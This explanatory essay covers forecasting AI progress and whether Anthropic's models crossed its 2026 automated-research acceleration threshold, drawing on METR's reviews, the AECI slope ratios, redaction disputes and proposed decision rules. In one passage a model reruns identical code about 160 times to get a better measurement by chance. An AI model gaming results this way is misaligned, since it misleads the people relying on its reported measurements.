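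How much to revise a forecast should depend on how precise the surprising result is. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. With a doubling time of 118 days, the trend predicted a horizon of about 8 hours. The measured 12 hours was half a doubling higher, but the confidence interval implied a standard error of roughly 0.9 doublings, so the measurement alone was not very surprising. Cotra had other reasons to revise, including the model's success on most of METR's longest tasks and agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler.

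Starting from 12 hours in February and doubling every 3.5 months gives almost exactly the guess of 100 hours. METR later estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, which suggests that Cotra had the rate about right. If the guess was too high, the error probably came from the starting level or the change of test, so assuming a slower rate would be the wrong fix.

After their forecast missed in November, Lifland and colleagues took a different approach. They kept their model of AI progress but discarded the simulated futures that didn't match METR's estimate, then forecast from the rest. This is quick and uses the new evidence consistently. But the remaining futures come from the extreme end of a model that had just done badly, so the new forecast depends on the part of the model with the least support. When they also required the futures to match an estimate for May, they predicted slower progress.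 They looked for reasons the model had failed but could not reach strong conclusions.

A safer method is to keep several forecasting models and reweight them after each result. The evaluator multiplies each model's weight by the probability it gave to that result, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. For example, two models of the 50% horizon, one centred on 16 hours and the other on 43, might start with equal weights and ranges about as wide as Cotra's. A result of 27 hours would leave the weights almost unchanged, because it is nearly the same number of doublings from each centre. A result of 54 hours would give the 43-hour model about 88% of the weight.

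An evaluator should decide in advance what results would lead to a larger revision. Two results in a row above an 80% range would be a reasonable signal, since a calibrated forecaster would see that only about 1% of the time if the errors were independent. The evaluator should then test the old and new methods on the same past data and publish forecasts from both for the next few rounds. The original forecast should stay in the record with its date and score, so that nobody can mistake a revised forecast for a correct one.

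## Acting on an uncertain reading: Anthropic's research-acceleration threshold in 2026

A developer needs to write down what a threshold means before the results come in, just as a forecaster needs a resolution rule. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a good test of this because the 2026 measurements fell almost exactly on it. In August, Anthropic judged that it was just short of the threshold, while METR thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed it.

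### The definition

Under the Anthropic policy in force since 8 July 2026, the threshold can be met in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. It must also be plausible that the automation of research or engineering is a substantial cause, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

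For the earlier rate, Anthropic uses both the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations. The second comparison keeps ordinary progress after a slow period from looking like a doubling.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double that rate, effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

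The two conditions set different standards of proof. The pace must have doubled, or Anthropic must expect it to, but AI only has to be a plausible cause. An evaluator who finds a doubling and cannot rule out AI as a substantial cause should therefore conclude that a model has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic had clarified the definition in April, after readers found the February version's wording unclear. It said the change didn't significantly alter the substance.

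### What crossing it would change

Crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop development. For models at this level, the company plans ambitious security research, complete logs of its AI development work, systematic checks of its models' behavior and tougher tests of its safeguards. It also recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, such as protection against malicious insiders, including the chief executive, but says it can't commit to all of these alone. It has committed that, if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would delay development as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained.

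If Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, the most definite consequence is that it must arrange a full external review when redactions in its Risk Report prevent readers from judging the report's conclusions. The reviewers would see a version with only legally necessary redactions and publish their findings. Below the threshold, such a review is optional unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one. The difference between a reading of 1.9 and a reading of 2 can therefore determine whether external review is required.

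### The April reading

In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced the AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models and benchmarks link the two datasets, so AECI scores aren't comparable with scores on the public index.

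Anthropic fitted two-piece lines to the models that had each set a new high for the company. It put the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, and the slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

An invented example shows how the choice of breakpoint changes the apparent speed-up. Suppose an index has been rising by 12 points a year, with a new model exactly on the trend line every three months, and the latest model scores 6 points above the line. Measured from the previous model, the index has risen 9 points instead of 3, so progress looks three times as fast. Measured from three models back, it has risen 15 points instead of 9, so progress looks only 1.7 times as fast. Dividing the 6 points by the yearly trend puts the model six months ahead, which is a steadier description. If the next model is only one point above the line, it is one month ahead, and the first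 result looks more like a fluke than a faster rate.

Anthropic's ratio had other weaknesses. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score had wide error bars. Anthropic repeated the analysis with groups of benchmarks and models removed. It also reconstructed how the analysis would have looked at each earlier release, to check whether every new model had seemed like a break in the trend. The upward bend remained, but its size varied a lot. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty.

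Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up but gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the rate. The most direct was that it had interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and they had made those gains without significant help from AI. Outsiders were least able to check this reason because the research was confidential, although Anthropic gave external reviewers more detail.

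Its second reason was that any help from AI in building Mythos Preview, and so any effect of that help on the slope, came from earlier models. Nobody had yet seen how much Mythos Preview would help build its successors. This is a fair point about which model caused any acceleration, but it doesn't show that the company's pace is below the threshold. It also means that a model's contribution will appear in the slope only after the next models exist.

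Third, Anthropic argued that making researchers more productive doesn't speed up progress by the same factor, because they still need computing power to test their ideas. Technical staff estimated, on average, that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this sped up overall progress by a factor of less than two, and that reaching two would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

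Finally, when Anthropic followed up on early reports that the model had made major research contributions, the contributions turned out to be smaller than reported. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

Anthropic's overall decision depended most on daily experience with the model. The responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, judged that the model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In one session, the model finished some optimization work and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a better measurement by chance. Of 18 staff surveyed, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of scaffolding work. The company's standard research tasks no longer helped, because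 recent models had passed the human-level marks on nearly all of them. Anthropic said it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

In May, METR (2026), an outside reviewer, concluded that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the report's survey of model use for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted its earlier finding that people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public. Some of these objections also apply to the April survey, which included only 18 people.

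### How much faster researchers would have to work

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic, explains why doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. The first step follows from the policy's own example. If compute still grows threefold in a year, algorithms must improve 27-fold instead of threefold to reach 81-fold growth overall. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, that is three times the usual rate of improvement.

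The second step concerns experiments, which need computing power as well as labour. If the two matter equally and computing power follows its previous trend, tripling the rate of discovery takes a ninefold speed-up in labour (3 squared). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that tripling requires a speed-up of four to nine times under a range of assumptions. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary speed-up might be about ten times.

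Anthropic's April estimate implies a much larger figure, around 40 times. The next table shows how much depends on this, assuming that the speed-up in overall progress equals the speed-up in labour raised to a fixed power. The 4-fold speed-up is from the April survey, and the 12-fold one from informal polls of Anthropic staff in October.

| Labour speed-up needed to double progress | Overall speed-up if labour is 4 times as fast | Overall speed-up if labour is 12 times as fast |
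|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 9 times | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 40 times | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Even the October polls leave Anthropic short of the threshold if its own figure is used, but they place it over the threshold if the requirement is ninefold. People who disagree about whether AI has doubled progress therefore disagree partly about how much research depends on labour, which no test of a model can settle.

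The inputs are doubtful as well. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that a literal fourfold speed-up would be like each employee doing four hours of work every hour, in meetings and thinking as well as coding, and calls this very unlikely. Code counts can also mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were each contributing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026, but says that this almost certainly overstates the true gain.

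In a July note, METR (2026) tried to use the growth in code to estimate how much faster researchers had become. One calculation, which allowed for AI helping more with unimportant code, gave a speed-up of 2.3 to 2.7 times. That could still be too high, because AI may write longer code for the same job, and people may now write code that wasn't worth their time before. METR also noted that researchers could be more than twice as fast while the company's overall speed-up remained well below 2.

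### From the August report to the share offering

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August. According to Benzinga (2026), AI had significantly sped up the company's research but had not yet doubled its pace. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction.

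*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, closer to the threshold than the public version indicated. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that the overall acceleration might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

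Anthropic's argument changed between April and August. In April, the slope ratios it had measured were mostly or entirely around 2 or higher, and it argued mainly that AI wasn't the cause. By August it accepted that AI was speeding up its work considerably, but argued that the effect was too small to meet the threshold. Each argument may have been right when Anthropic made it. But if a company can rely on a different condition each time, outsiders need to see its full assessment of both conditions every time.

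Later system cards gave speed-up figures below 2. Mowshowitz reports a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the card for Claude Opus 5.5, in late September, and about 1.7 from one for a Haiku model. In early November, according to Cotra, Anthropic told prospective investors in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatic acceleration. The phrase shows that the company no longer treated the threshold as distant, but not how likely it thought this was, because companies tend to describe risks broadly in such filings to avoid being sued by investors over omissions.

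### METR's assessment and review

On 5 November, METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic was progressing and a separate review of the relevant part of the August Risk Report.

For the assessment, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

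METR's overall estimate was about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Most but not all of the team agreed with the estimate. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks and leaves open how far the gains extend to work that is hard to specify and grade.

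The main public evidence is again the AECI. METR's estimates varied with the method:

| Analysis | Progress since October 2025 compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes largely from changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and Brinsa notes that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the combined figure is the misleading one.

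METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding is relevant to the last part of Anthropic's definition, which concerns whether the trend is likely to continue.

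The second document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because Anthropic intended the threshold to give warning at the start of a feedback loop, before the pace became extreme.

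### Cause and correlation

Progress can speed up even when no research is automated. Epoch AI linked the 2024 acceleration to reasoning models, and hiring could also speed up progress. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the company's speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

METR's 80% is a subjective estimate, and even if it is right, whether Anthropic has reached the threshold depends on how the threshold is read. If progress is exactly twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level. Anthropic would then be below the threshold if AI has to double progress by itself, but would have reached it if total progress has to double with AI as a substantial cause.

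The wording of the policy supports the second interpretation. Cotra reads it that way and concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. But in April Anthropic wrote that it cared about the part of the acceleration due to AI, and its public statement in August compared the pace of research with what it would be without AI. Anthropic could end this argument by adding a sentence to the policy that states which interpretation it intends.

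The baseline is a stronger point in Anthropic's favour. METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which makes the later rise look larger. If an earlier run of three generations was 10% faster than METR's baseline, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.7.

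According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. The top of that range is at the bottom of what METR considered unsurprising, so METR's evidence suggests the forecast was low but doesn't prove it wrong. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. The team therefore had no earlier prediction of fast progress to defend, which is some reason to take the evidence behind its conclusion seriously.

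### Internal models and hidden evidence

Someone who looks only at released models can argue that Mythos Preview was a one-off step and that progress afterwards was no faster than before. But several unreleased models continue the steeper line, which makes a lasting change more likely. Mowshowitz attributes the rise from about 1.7 to 1.9 to including these models.

METR plotted the unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees could first use them. The dates must mark the same event for every model. If an evaluator dated old models by public release and new ones by internal use, and internal use came two months earlier, six months of progress would appear to have taken four, which alone would make the pace look 1.5 times as fast.

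The best evidence is the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. Readers can therefore examine the 1.9 figure and its weaknesses, but not why METR's overall judgement stayed near 2 despite them. METR warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic argues that the redacted details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's concern is reasonable, because publishing a method that speeds up research could bring the danger closer, but it applies much better to a description of the method than to a single number for how much faster the company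 is going.

METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and had the right to say when a redaction mattered. Its independence still had limits. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through, it withdrew a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

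### Who decides

Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust of their decision. External review becomes mandatory when Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, so METR's disagreement does not trigger the requirement.

An advantage of this arrangement is that the officer sees how staff use the models and knows which discoveries came from people, information that mostly never appears in benchmark scores. But the officer works for a company that gains from continuing, and the officer cannot publish the reasons in full. The Trust could have asked for an external review of the August report, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not. Anthropic still gave METR unusually deep access for a review two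 days before the report came out, but this was voluntary, and future management could decide otherwise.

### Writing the rule in advance

Anthropic, or any other developer with a threshold like this, could remove much of the dispute by fixing the estimator beforehand. It would specify the version of the index, which benchmarks to include, how to add new ones, which models count and how to date them. It should also fix the period over which it measures the recent rate. Comparing the latest twelve months with a stated baseline avoids having to search for a breakpoint.

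The baseline should be a number, published before the next model exists. "The fastest rate of extended progress" is less precise than it sounds, because the fastest of several noisy periods was usually fast partly by luck. Recalculating the baseline each time would also mean that revising a benchmark could move the threshold. If the published baseline were 12 points a year, everyone would know that the threshold was 24.

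The next decision is what to do when the estimate is close to the threshold. If the developer waits until the whole confidence interval is above 2, it will act very late, because estimates of a rate stay uncertain for several models. If it acts whenever any part of the interval is above 2, it will act almost all the time. A probability is more useful. Treating METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a rough probability distribution around 1.9 gives about a 40% chance that the pace had at least doubled. Each range of probabilities could then have its own response, as in this illustration:

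| Chance that the pace has doubled | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Measure again after the next model. |
| 10% to 50% | Give an outside reviewer the private data, finish preparing the safeguards and measure every month. |
| Above 50% | Treat the threshold as crossed until the chance falls below 25%. |

METR's result would be in the middle row, so it would trigger the external review automatically, without anyone first deciding whether 1.97 counts as 2. A false alarm there would waste little effort. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks of staff time, plus the time of the people it interviewed. The gap between 50% and 25% in the last row stops the developer from turning safeguards on and off whenever the estimate moves slightly. Anthropic's policy suggests that earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible, but it doesn't yet define any.

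The probabilities should account for both the choice of method and the uncertainty in the scores. The developer also needs a separate rule for deciding whether AI caused the faster pace. Since AI need only be a plausible cause under the policy, the developer could treat it as a substantial cause by default once the pace has doubled, unless an outside reviewer who has seen the evidence agrees that something else explains the change. In April, this rule would have required a reviewer to confirm what Anthropic had found in its interviews.

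The developer and the reviewer should also agree on the reviewer's access before there is a result to dispute. Their agreement should list the data the reviewer will receive, prevent the developer from dropping a check halfway through, and name the figures the reviewer may publish whatever the result. The slope ratio, its range and the estimated share due to AI would be enough for most readers and would give competitors little help. A second reviewer could study the evidence that has to stay secret without knowing the first reviewer's answer. If both reached the same answer, the public would have better reason to trust it than if it rested on one reviewer's word.
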